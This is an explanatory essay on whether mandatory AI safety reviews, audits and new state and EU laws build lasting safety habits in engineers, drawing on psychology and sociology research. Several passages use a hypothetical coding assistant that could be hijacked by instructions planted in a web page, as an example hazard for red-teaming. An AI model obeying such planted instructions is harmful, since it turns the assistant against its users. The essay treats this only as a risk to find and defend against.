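# Do mandatory safety reviews and audits make AI engineers more safety-minded?

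## Safety reviews, dispositions and how to tell habit from compliance

A mandatory safety review is an examination of an AI system's risks that staff must complete before they can continue work on the system. A law, a funder or the employer may impose it. The largest AI developers set up these reviews voluntarily, and legislators in the European Union and several American states have since made parts of them law.

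A safety review can reduce risk by stopping or changing a dangerous system, whatever its builders think about safety. It can also change the builders, so that they look for hazards on their next project without being required to. This second effect matters because engineers make many small choices about training data, software permissions and access rights that reviewers never see. It is uncertain whether reviews create lasting habits and attitudes or only get engineers to complete the paperwork. Few researchers have studied AI engineers directly, and most of them relied on interviews.

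### From proposal to release

Companies' procedures differ, so this case is a composite. An imaginary large developer is using a new general-purpose model to build an assistant that writes and runs code.

At the proposal stage, an engineer on the team fills in an impact assessment, which describes what the system is for, who will use it, whom it could harm and what the team will do about each harm. For the coding assistant, she might write that it could delete a customer's files, or that an attacker could plant instructions in a web page that the assistant reads. A reviewer from outside the team sends back questions and may demand changes before the project gets computing time. This step is the most likely to teach the engineer something, because she has to think of the hazards herself.

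After training, the model reaches a release gate. The company has decided in advance not to release a model whose dangerous capabilities exceed a set threshold until certain protections are in place. Specialist testers measure whether the model can, for example, give expert help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack without human direction. Most of the engineers who built the model do little at this stage except hand it over and fix what the testers find. A gate could therefore make a release much safer without changing the builders' habits.

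The next step is the sign-off, a named person's recorded approval that a project needs before it can move to another stage. The signature ties the decision to someone who may have to explain it later. It may also let everyone else on the team conclude that the risk is now the signatory's responsibility.

In an audit, someone outside the team checks whether staff followed the required practices and whether those practices work. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) separates technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system does, from process-oriented audits, which examine its developer's governance and quality control. A technology-oriented auditor would attack the coding assistant with planted instructions, while a process-oriented auditor would read the impact assessment and check whether anyone acted on the reviewer's questions. Mökander writes that safety audits in older industries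 serve mainly to assess and improve an organisation's safety culture, meaning its shared beliefs, values and practices concerning risk. He also warns that they can turn into box-ticking, which wastes resources and creates a false sense of security.

Current audits of AI developers seldom look deeply into the organisation itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system's properties. They want auditors to see governance records, interview staff and periodically assess safety culture in depth. Until that happens, a clean audit is weak evidence of how engineers behave between reviews.

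### Which reviews are compulsory in late 2026

An employer's own rules are compulsory for its staff whether or not a law requires them. SB 53 now requires the largest developers in California to have such rules. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the statute's text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the framework must address, among other things, capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors and internal governance. It must also address the review of risk assessments and protections "as part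 of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the model's release. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 leaves the content of the review to the company. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for state legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the approach "very light-touch" and notes that the bill sets no standards for what developers disclose. It also records that legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. One argument for this restraint comes from AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Two companies can therefore both obey SB 53 while one puts an engineer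 through a searching discussion and the other has her fill in a web form.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk explains that large developers must then implement, publish and adhere to their own framework. The state attorney general announced an enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers have until January 1 to register. The legislature originally passed an audit requirement too, but negotiators removed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

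Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is the first American state law to require an annual outside audit of large frontier developers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers do not have to publish a framework or submit to an audit until January 1, 2028. Under an earlier, engrossed text of the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its duties, and the lead auditor must sign the results. The auditor measures each company against the framework that the company wrote, so a company that commits to less can pass more easily.

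The European Union has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

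The Act's separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery, toys and lifts. An engineer building a hiring tool for the European market in December 2026 may well face a company review, but will not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

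A federal law could still change the American rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

All of these laws place their main duties on companies. Engineers encounter these laws only through the forms, meetings and deadlines their employers create in response, so a study of "the effect of SB 53" on engineers would really be a study of several different company procedures.

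### The parts of a safety-minded disposition

A safety-minded disposition is a stable tendency to notice, raise and act on risks, even when nobody requires or checks it. Compliance is doing what a rule requires because the rule requires it. Psychologists call the shift from compliance to disposition internalisation, in which a person adopts the rule's purpose as their own. Compliance is still valuable, since a hazard that an engineer logs grudgingly is still in the log, but it doesn't extend to risks the rule leaves out.

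Four things go into the disposition, and they can come apart.

Attention means noticing hazards. For example, an engineer sees that a new feature gives the coding assistant permission to overwrite a customer's database, and recognizes the danger. A good checklist or a short course can sharpen attention without changing what engineers care about.

A person's attitude to safety is how much they value it relative to speed, convenience or a better product. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires, which are cheap to run but easy to distort, because staff know which answers their employer would like. Related surveys measure safety climate, which is how much staff say their organisation really values safety. Because safety climate describes the organisation, a company's score can rise without any individual engineer becoming more careful.

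A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers with little deliberation. The engineer opens the hazard log whenever she changes the assistant's permissions, as a driver checks the mirror before pulling out. Repetition can build a habit in someone who doesn't care about its purpose. It can also build a useless habit, such as opening the log and typing "none".

The last part is willingness to act even when it requires personal sacrifice. Two days before launch, the engineer tells her manager that it should wait. A colleague may notice the same problem, care about it and log hazards faithfully, but still say nothing.

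A study supports conclusions only about what it measures. If engineers score higher on a safety questionnaire after a year of reviews, their stated attitudes have changed, but that doesn't show whether they would delay a launch over a safety concern.

### Four tests

A compliant engineer and a safety-minded one behave alike while a reviewer is watching. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine behavior the requirement does not cover, which they can do with four tests.

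Safety-minded engineers should keep listing hazards after their company abolishes its impact assessment, when engineers who were only complying no longer have a reason to. Researchers need to wait some months before measuring this, because old templates stay in use and staff may expect the requirement to return. A decline could also reflect a lack of time, if the company withdrew the working hours it had set aside for the assessment.

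A safety habit should also carry over to unreviewed work. Researchers can check this while the review requirement is still in place by looking at projects too small or too early to qualify. The carryover can look larger than it is if the reviewed and unreviewed projects share a template that prompts engineers to list hazards, and smaller if the reviewed project takes up time the engineer would have spent being careful elsewhere.

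Engineers with a disposition towards safety should act safely even when they believe nobody is looking. A project without a safety review may still be observed, since a manager may read the hazard log. Better evidence comes from choices that engineers do not expect anyone to check, such as whether they revoke access rights that a test version of the assistant no longer needs. To study these choices, researchers have to observe something the engineer thinks is private, which raises questions of consent. Some engineers also act safely when unwatched because they are generally conscientious and follow every rule. Researchers can distinguish them from engineers who care about the hazard by studying work to which no rule applies.

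Finally, safety-minded engineers should keep up the behaviour even when it means missing a deadline, annoying a manager or getting a smaller bonus. Logging most hazards takes only a few minutes, so a full log is weak evidence that they would.

SB 53 makes speaking up less risky for some employees. It protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report serious dangers. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what the company did about the report. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An engineer who trains models but has no risk-management role would have to rely on the state's general protection for employees who report violations of law. If reports increase after a company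 opens an anonymous channel, safety may well benefit, but the increase does not show that staff have become braver, because the channel makes reporting less risky.

### The selection effect

Even if behaviour passes all four tests, the review may not have caused it. The main alternative explanation is a selection effect, in which groups differ because of who joins or leaves, not because anyone changed.

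Turnover alone can double a company's average hazard logging. In an invented example, a company has ten engineers. Five log four hazards per project and five log none, so the average is two. The company introduces a review, and the five who log none resign because they dislike the paperwork. The average rises to four, although every remaining engineer behaves exactly as before. The increase also appears on unreviewed projects and will persist if the review ends.

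Selection can occur at other points too. Careful people may prefer to join a company known for its reviews. Managers may assign their most careful staff to the projects that face review, or try out a new procedure on teams that volunteered for it. Selection can also bias results against reviews, if safety-minded engineers come to regard the review as a sham and quit.

Following the same people over time removes much of the problem, provided the researchers keep track of those who leave. Randomly choosing which projects or teams undergo review removes most of the rest. Comparing staff at a company that has reviews with staff at one without them does not reduce the problem.

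### A worked comparison

The following numbers are invented averages of hazards logged per project. A company introduces a mandatory review for some randomly chosen projects and later lets the review lapse. No engineer joins or leaves.

| | Before the review | While the review is in force | After it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed projects | 2 | 6 | 2.3 |
| The same engineers' unreviewed projects | 2 | 2.2 | not measured |
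| Projects of engineers never reviewed | 2 | 2.1 | not measured |

On its own, the rise from 2 to 6 shows that logging tripled where the company required it, but not why.

Among engineers who never faced review, logging rose from 2 to 2.1 hazards per project, perhaps because of a new software tool or an accident in the news. Subtracting that common trend from the rise on reviewed projects gives the effect of the review on those projects: (6 − 2) − (2.1 − 2) = 3.9 hazards per project.

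The same subtraction for the reviewed engineers' other work gives a spillover of (2.2 − 2) − (2.1 − 2) = 0.1, so less than 3% of the review's effect carried over to projects it did not cover. This also counts against selection, because the same people in the same months logged 6 hazards on reviewed projects and 2.2 on unreviewed ones. If the review had merely gathered careful people, both figures would be high.

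When the review lapses, logging falls to 2.3, which is 0.3 above the starting point. If the common trend of 0.1 still holds, the remaining effect is 0.2, or about 5% of the original. On these numbers, the review produced almost only compliance. The case for a changed disposition would be strong if logging had risen to 5 on the unreviewed projects and stayed at 5 on the reviewed ones after the lapse.

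The small differences deserve less trust than the large ones. Suppose hazards turn up independently, so that each count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. To have an 80% chance of detecting a spillover of 0.1 at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 6,500 projects for each of the four averages in that calculation, compared with fewer than ten for the effect of 3.9. A real company could establish that spillover was small, but it could hardly tell 0.1 from zero.

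Two of the four tests can't be applied, because the log doesn't record what engineers did unobserved or what they risked by speaking up. The number of entries also doesn't show how useful they were, since engineers who must log hazards can pad the list with trivial ones. If none of the four extra entries per project led anyone to change the product, even the rise to 6 was symbolic compliance, a procedure that looks like safety work while the underlying practice stays the same. To find out, the company would have to record what happened to each hazard after someone logged it, and how often an engineer asked for a delay.

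## Theories of how a requirement changes, or fails to change, attitudes

At the invented company, hazard logging fell almost to its old level after the review lapsed. Psychologists have described several ways in which a requirement could have a more lasting effect, each of which depends on conditions that a company may or may not meet. Other theories, many of them from economics and sociology, explain why a requirement might change nothing or even make people less careful.

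### Compliance, identification and internalisation

*Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) restates a model of social influence Kelman developed in the 1950s. In compliance, a person goes along with someone else to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, she goes along because the relationship is part of how she sees herself. In internalisation, she accepts the behaviour because it fits values she already holds.

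Which process occurs depends largely on where the other person's power comes from. If the reviewer of the coding assistant can withhold computing time, and the engineer has no say in how she fills in the form, the model predicts compliance, meaning that she will list hazards where the reviewer can see them. Identification is more likely if she admires the reviewer and the reviewer treats spotting hazards as part of being a good engineer. She will then list hazards even when unobserved, but perhaps only while that relationship is on her mind, so the behaviour may fade when she changes teams. Internalisation requires a reviewer she considers expert and trustworthy, who shows her that a planted instruction would ruin the assistant's reliability, which she already cares about.

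Kelman tested the model in an experiment published in 1958. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as powerful, attractive, credible or none of these. The students then answered three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker on their minds but not watching, and one with neither. Students who had heard the powerful speaker expressed the new attitude only under surveillance. Those who had heard the attractive speaker expressed it whenever he was on their minds, and those who had heard the credible speaker expressed it on all three questionnaires. This supports looking at engineers' unwatched work to tell whether they are safety-minded or only complying, although a shift in opinion after one recording is very different from years of engineering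 practice.

In an earlier experiment, Kelman had seventh-graders write essays after hearing a message about comic books that contradicted their views. Strong instructions and a guaranteed reward produced the most agreement with the message in the essays, but pupils with more freedom changed their private attitudes more. A company that pushes hard for complete hazard logs may therefore get them without changing many engineers' attitudes toward safety.

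Internalised behaviour is also harder to recognise in review documents. Kelman describes it as more idiosyncratic and flexible than behaviour from the other two processes, so an engineer who has internalised the purpose of a review may ignore half the template and write three pages about a hazard it omits. He adds that people do not always act on an internalised value when it conflicts with another, so the same engineer may care about the hazard and still put the launch date first.

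### Self-determination theory

Kelman's categories barely cover an engineer who logs hazards in private because she would otherwise feel guilty. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, does cover her case. Gagné and Deci (2005), in *Self-determination theory and work motivation*, arrange motives on a scale from controlled to autonomous. External regulation is at the controlled end, where she logs the hazard because her manager checks. Under introjected regulation, she logs it to avoid guilt or to feel worthy, so the pressure is internal but she hasn't accepted the reason for it. Under identified regulation, she logs it because she thinks the log protects customers, and under integrated regulation, because being careful is part of who she is. Intrinsic motivation, enjoying the hunt for flaws itself, is a separate kind of autonomous motive.

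The word "identified" can mislead here because it has two meanings. *Self-determination theory in the workplace* (Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that in Kelman's theory people identify with a person or group, whereas in self-determination theory they identify with the value of an activity. An engineer who copies an admired reviewer without seeing the point of the log has identified only in Kelman's sense.

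According to the theory, people move towards the autonomous end when they feel competent at the task, connected to the people around them and free in how they act. Competence and connection help them internalize a rule, but autonomy determines whether they endorse it or merely feel guilty about breaking it.

Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, tested three ways of supporting autonomy in a laboratory: giving a meaningful reason for a task, acknowledging how people felt about it, and conveying choice. Each led to more internalisation, measured partly by how long people kept at the task when they were free to stop. Gagné and Deci recount that when two or three of the supports were present, the people who continued longest also valued the task more and felt freer doing it, but when one or none was present, those who continued longest valued it less and felt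 less free. So even behaviour that isn't required can come from introjection, and a researcher who counts voluntary log entries would also have to ask engineers why they made them.

A mandatory review is compatible with this theory. Gagné and Deci argue that internalisation requires structures and limits, because these are what people internalise. The theory predicts that an engineer will do hazard analysis even on unreviewed work if the company explains the purpose, admits that the form is tedious and lets her choose the method. Without those supports, it predicts that she will fill in the same form grudgingly.

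Gagné and Deci describe the nearest evidence from professional training, a study of medical students. Students whose instructors supported their autonomy adopted the course's values more fully, and this predicted their behavior six months after the course ended. Gagné and colleagues report that, across workplaces, performance is best explained by identified regulation (doing work because one values it), while external regulation (doing it for rewards or to avoid punishment) has a negligible effect. These workplace findings are correlational, and performing well may lead people to value their work.

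### Habit through repetition

Engineers could form habits even if they never come to value the review. *How are habits formed* (Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2010) studied habit formation in 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students. Each chose a healthy behaviour, such as eating fruit with lunch, and tried to do it after the same daily event every day for 84 days. They regularly rated how automatic the behaviour felt on a scale from 0 to 42.

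The researchers fitted each person's ratings to the curve *y = a − be^(−cx)*, where *y* is automaticity on day *x*, *a* is the level at which it stops rising, *b* is the total rise and *c* is the speed. On this curve, early repetitions raise automaticity the most. With the median values of *a* = 35, *b* = 30 and *c* = 0.042, automaticity starts at 5 and reaches about 15 after ten days and about 33 after 66.

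The median time to reach 95% of the final level was 66 days, and the range was 18 to 254. Of the 82 people with enough data, these figures cover only the 39 whose ratings fitted the curve well. Any time beyond 84 days is an extrapolation, because the study ended then. Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Form a Habit*, reviewed 20 studies of health habits and found medians of 59 to 66 days, means of 106 to 154, and individual times from 4 to 335. They rated 11 of the studies at high risk of bias.

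For reviews, the number of repetitions is a bigger obstacle than the number of days. An engineer who completes four impact assessments a year would need more than sixteen years to do 66 of them. Missing a single day did little harm in the study by Lally and colleagues, but they cite earlier research in which people who missed a week of exercise were less likely to continue, and the gap between quarterly assessments is far longer. The volunteers in Lally's study had also picked behaviours they wanted to adopt, and Singh and colleagues found that habits people choose for themselves are generally stronger.

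The theory gives more support to small, frequent steps with a fixed trigger, such as opening the hazard log whenever the assistant's permissions change. But recognising an unfamiliar hazard takes far more thought than following a habit.

Hospital hand-washing provides a test of a simple behaviour under a real requirement. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023) analysed more than 40 million observations of hospital hand-washing and 12 million of gym attendance. It treated a habit as formed when a person's behaviour became highly predictable from its context, which typically took weeks for hand-washing and months for going to the gym. The hospital staff had to wear badges that recorded their hand-washing, according to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*.

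Hengchen Dai and colleagues studied data from the same badge company on more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals, as described in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Electronic monitoring greatly increased hand-washing, though the gains began to fade after about two years. When monitoring stopped, hand-washing fell below its pre-monitoring level. The badge may have become part of the setting that triggered hand-washing, which would explain why the behaviour was predictable but did not last. A smaller study of a surgical department, *Hand hygiene compliance of healthcare workers*, likewise found that doctors and nurses soon returned to old routines after a feedback programme ended.

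### Attitudes that follow actions

A single act may change what someone believes, without repetition. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the tasks +1.35 on average, on a scale from −5 to +5. Those paid $20 rated them −0.05, and those who told no lie rated them −0.45.

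The explanation came from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. Students paid $20 had a good enough reason to lie, but those paid only $1 didn't, so they reduced the discomfort by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad.

The theory implies that a safety review is more likely to change engineers' attitudes when the pressure to comply is slight. An engineer who writes a serious hazard analysis after a mild request may conclude that she cares about hazards. If she would be dismissed for refusing, she can tell herself that she had no choice, as she can under most mandatory reviews.

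A large replication has weakened this part of the theory. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Some wrote an essay against their own view after being reminded that taking part was voluntary, others wrote one because they were told to, and a third group chose to write on a neutral topic. Having a choice made no significant difference to attitudes, but writing against one's own view did, compared with writing the neutral essay. The original 1983 study had found a very large effect of choice, with only ten people in each group.

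This is mildly encouraging for compulsory reviews, because people's attitudes shifted even when they were instructed to write. Willem Sleegers, one of the replicators, told the Association for Psychological Science that the shift tends to support the theory's core hypothesis (*Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*). The shift could equally come from thinking up arguments and finding them persuasive, without any discomfort. Neither explanation establishes whether the change would last until the engineer's next project.

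Whatever causes the change in attitude, its direction depends on what the engineer writes. An engineer who must describe how an attacker could hijack the coding assistant may become more worried about hijacking. If the company has her argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, the same process should make her more comfortable with it. Many sign-off documents are closer to the second exercise.

### Crowding out and moral licensing

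Crowding out is the first of these theories to explain why hand-washing would fall below its starting level. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey, in *Not Just for the Money* (1997), argued that an outside incentive makes the desired behaviour more worthwhile to people but can also weaken any motive they already had. It weakens that motive only if people experience the incentive as controlling. If they experience it as support or recognition, Frey expected it to strengthen their own motive.

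Suppose an engineer logs two hazards per project because she cares about safety. A requirement adds four entries but weakens her own motivation, so she logs one fewer voluntarily and five in total. When the requirement ends, she stops logging the four required entries but her motivation does not recover, so she logs only one. A colleague who never cared has no motivation to lose and goes from zero to four and back to zero. The theory therefore predicts that a controlling review does the most damage to engineers who already cared about safety.

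Laboratory evidence supports the idea that some incentives weaken people's own motivation. Gagné and Deci cite a meta-analysis of 128 experiments in which tangible rewards reduced people's interest in an activity for its own sake, except when the rewards were unexpected, while positive feedback increased it. Individual studies have found that surveillance, deadlines and evaluation can also reduce this interest, and experiments on control and fines suggest a similar risk outside the laboratory. However, a safety review might crowd out concern for a customer's data, which is different from interest in a puzzle.

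Dai suggested that crowding out caused the drop in hand-washing, but said the team had no data on the underlying psychology, according to Washington University in St. Louis. The staff may instead have read the end of monitoring as a sign that management no longer cared. A company could test between these explanations by telling staff why it was ending a review and checking whether compliance still dropped.

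Moral licensing could also make people less careful, but while reviews are still required. According to this theory, people feel entitled to behave worse after doing something good. An engineer who has just passed a demanding review might grant the next test version of an AI assistant more access than it needs. The theory predicts a negative spillover, in which engineers take less care with unreviewed work just after a review.

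Licensing is a weaker reason for concern than crowding out, and the evidence for it has become less convincing. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Irene Blanken and colleagues, 2015) combined 91 studies and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Several direct replications have failed, and later analysts concluded that journals' preference for positive results had inflated the average. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Amanda Rotella and colleagues, 2023) found a sizeable effect when someone observed the good deed and very little when nobody did. Reviewers observe the engineer's good deed, so licensing remains possible. But *Licensing Effect in Consumer Choice* (Uzma Khan and Ravi Dhar, 2006) found that the effect shrank when people imagined doing community service as a penalty instead of volunteering for it. An engineer probably gives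 herself little credit for filling in a compulsory form.

### Symbolic compliance

All these theories assume that the review reaches the engineer as a serious demand, but it may not. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal structures because regulators, investors and the public expect them. When a structure would interfere with daily work, managers keep it but loosen its connection to the work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. To protect this arrangement, managers avoid close inspection and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

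A company that must look careful and also launch quickly has a reason to decouple its reviews from its launch decisions. Its engineers can tell that it has done so from what happens to the risks they report. If an engineer reports that the coding assistant can overwrite a customer's database, hears nothing and sees the product launch on time, she learns that the assessment matters little. Her indifference on the next project would be a reasonable response to that experience, and better training would not fix it.

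The law can encourage organizations to comply in form only. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist who studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, argued in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) that employers get to define compliance when a law is vague, regulates procedures more than results and has weak enforcement. Many created anti-discrimination offices and grievance procedures. In later work, Edelman argued that judges came to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether they worked. Corporate privacy officers may be a more recent example of such a structure.

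California's SB 53 meets part of that description, since each developer writes the framework it must follow. Illinois will have auditors check developers against frameworks the developers wrote. Both states can punish a company that breaks its commitments, so enforcement won't necessarily be weak. Edelman also acknowledged that a symbolic structure could gain substance, for example when the people hired to run it pushed for real change.

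Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a different failure in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can seldom examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's controls over it, and the organisation rearranges itself to be easy to audit. Sometimes this leaves the real work unchanged. In other cases, staff shift their effort to whatever leaves a record. For engineers, that second outcome would be a lasting change of habit for the worse, because they would become fluent at documentation and spend less time on checks that nobody can see.

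Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this criticism to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They count model-focused audits and documentation among the "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" that companies perform without considering how these lead to safe outcomes. They recommend making particular people responsible for questioning safety claims, but caution that assigning the role is not enough, citing experiments in which a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or colleagues saw it as a procedure.

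### Why AI may be a hard case

In the preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), David Manheim argues that even a sincere company might struggle to build careful habits around AI. He notes that most safety cultures grew around routines, such as checklists and drills, that deal with present dangers. People who are regularly exposed to a danger, or who suffer when something fails, keep paying attention. Many AI risks are rare, lie in the future and fall on people other than the developers, so an engineer can neglect them for years without noticing any consequence. Safety cultures also usually rest on some agreement about what can go wrong, but specialists disagree about which AI risks are real. Manheim adds that the field inherited its norms from academia, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups that prize speed.

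The argument applies much more to some AI hazards than to others. If the coding assistant deletes files, customers complain within days and the engineer may spend her weekend restoring them. That is close to the feedback a factory worker gets from a dangerous machine. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its builders may not see any harm until it is catastrophic. Reviews might therefore build good habits around ordinary failures without making engineers more alert to the extreme ones that laws such as SB 53 target.

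Manheim thinks companies can partly fill the gap. Risk analysis can identify dangers before they cause harm. In red-teaming, people attack their own system to find its weaknesses, which turns a remote possibility into a failure they can watch. An engineer who sees a planted instruction take over her AI assistant in ten minutes has had something like a near miss. But she gets that experience only if she takes part, and at a typical release gate, specialists run the attacks while the builders wait for a list of fixes.

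Manheim argues that most safety measures become box-ticking when people don't care about safety, and that audits help most once a company has prioritized safety culture. An audit that depends on people caring about safety can't do much to make them care. He thinks a more modest use of audits in the near term is to make a company's lack of safety common knowledge, which would put outside pressure on its managers.

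### Whether a company can install a culture

Kroll and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who criticised engineers for treating culture as something to install, like an operating system. On this view, a safety culture grows out of an organisation's history, its distribution of power and the meanings people attach to their work, and transplanting its elements has no predictable effect on risk. If that is right, it may be a mistake to ask whether mandatory reviews make engineers safety-minded, because the question assumes that a review has a predictable effect wherever it is introduced.

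Given this objection, researchers could not establish that a review makes engineers more careful by the same amount at every company that adopts it. A result from one developer might not hold at another where reviewers lack the authority to delay a launch.

An effect that depends on circumstances is still an effect, so it still makes sense to ask whether reviews make engineers more safety-minded. Kroll and colleagues themselves write that organisations may try to cultivate safety-oriented norms through training, incentives and "sustained participation in well-tested organizational processes". They also report that some team training substantially improves safety when it helps people overcome barriers such as hierarchy. Both statements imply that taking part in a process can change how people act. Researchers can study when this happens by comparing the same review under different managers,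 incentives and rules about who can stop a launch.

Kroll and colleagues distinguish an engineer's disposition from its results. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. Those engineers already had the disposition that a review is supposed to create. Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to raise a concern protects nobody unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive. A review could therefore make every engineer safety-minded and still fail to prevent an accident.

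### Predictions that could fail

Several of these theories can hold at once. One engineer may internalise the purpose of a review from a good reviewer while her colleague pads the log, and their company may ignore what they both write. Each theory still makes a prediction that observation could contradict.

| Theory | Prediction for a safety review | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
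| Kelman's three processes | A reviewer with power but no credibility gets hazard reports only where the reviewer can see them | Engineers under such a reviewer report just as many hazards on work they believe is private |
| Self-determination theory | Giving reasons, acknowledging tedium and allowing choice increase care on unreviewed work | Randomly chosen teams with all three supports take no more care there than teams with none |
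| Habit formation | Frequent checks with a fixed trigger outlast the requirement, while rare assessments do not | Engineers drop daily checks as soon as the requirement ends, although the trigger remains |
| Attitudes following actions | Engineers who must write a serious account of a hazard come to rate it as graver | Their ratings match those of engineers who wrote about something else |
| Crowding out | After a controlling review ends, engineers who were already careful log fewer hazards than before it began | They log as many as before, or more |
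| Moral licensing | Engineers take more risks on unreviewed work just after passing a review | They take no more risks than engineers still waiting for theirs |
| Decoupling and symbolic compliance | Where the law is vague and enforcement weak, reviews rarely delay or alter a profitable product | Reviews often do so under those same conditions |
| Power's account of audit | Effort shifts towards safety work that leaves a record | Unrecorded checks increase as much as recorded ones |
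| Manheim's hard case | Routine paperwork builds little alertness to rare, delayed harms | It makes engineers as alert to those harms as to everyday failures |
| Culture as something no one can install | The same review has different effects where authority and incentives differ | It has much the same effect in very different companies |

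## Interviews and observation inside technology companies

To test most of these predictions, researchers would have to watch engineers doing work that nobody reviews, or compare teams chosen at random. They have seldom managed to do either inside technology companies, and have mostly asked people to describe their jobs instead.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI systems for a living. The studies cover responsible AI, the industry's name for work on the fairness, safety, privacy and accountability of AI systems. This work only partly overlaps with safety review. The tasks researchers have examined most are testing for unfair treatment of particular groups, making models' outputs explainable, and writing documentation.

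The reviewers collected peer-reviewed work published between 2018 and August 2025 and kept only studies in which people from industry took part. Researchers held interviews in 106 of these studies, with 27 participants on average, and used surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher questions people while they work, and only two included a controlled experiment. Such studies are good evidence of what practitioners believe is happening in their companies, but poor evidence of whether safety reviews caused it. All nine reviewers had published studies that met their own inclusion criteria, and five work at Microsoft, so they know the field well but reviewed it as insiders.

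### Awareness and routine

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers repeatedly interviewed developers who hadn't thought of fairness or explainability as part of their job before the interview. Some believed their work raised no such issues. In more recent studies, practitioners without formal responsible AI (RAI) duties can usually explain why RAI matters. Deng and colleagues call this a growth in awareness, which they distinguish from attitudes, defined as how much people value RAI when it competes with speed or accuracy. An engineer can be fully aware, and able to explain how a coding assistant might harm customers, but never check the one she is building for those harms.

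Most of the evidence for this growth compares different people in different years. Companies have created more specialist RAI jobs over that time, so later samples may contain more specialists. Vaast avoided this problem in a 2025 study, described by Deng and colleagues, by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. At the second interview, they perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whatever their own experience of RAI work. Turnover can't explain this result, but the practitioners were describing the world around them more than their own conduct. ChatGPT had also appeared between the two interviews, so company reviews are only one of many possible causes.

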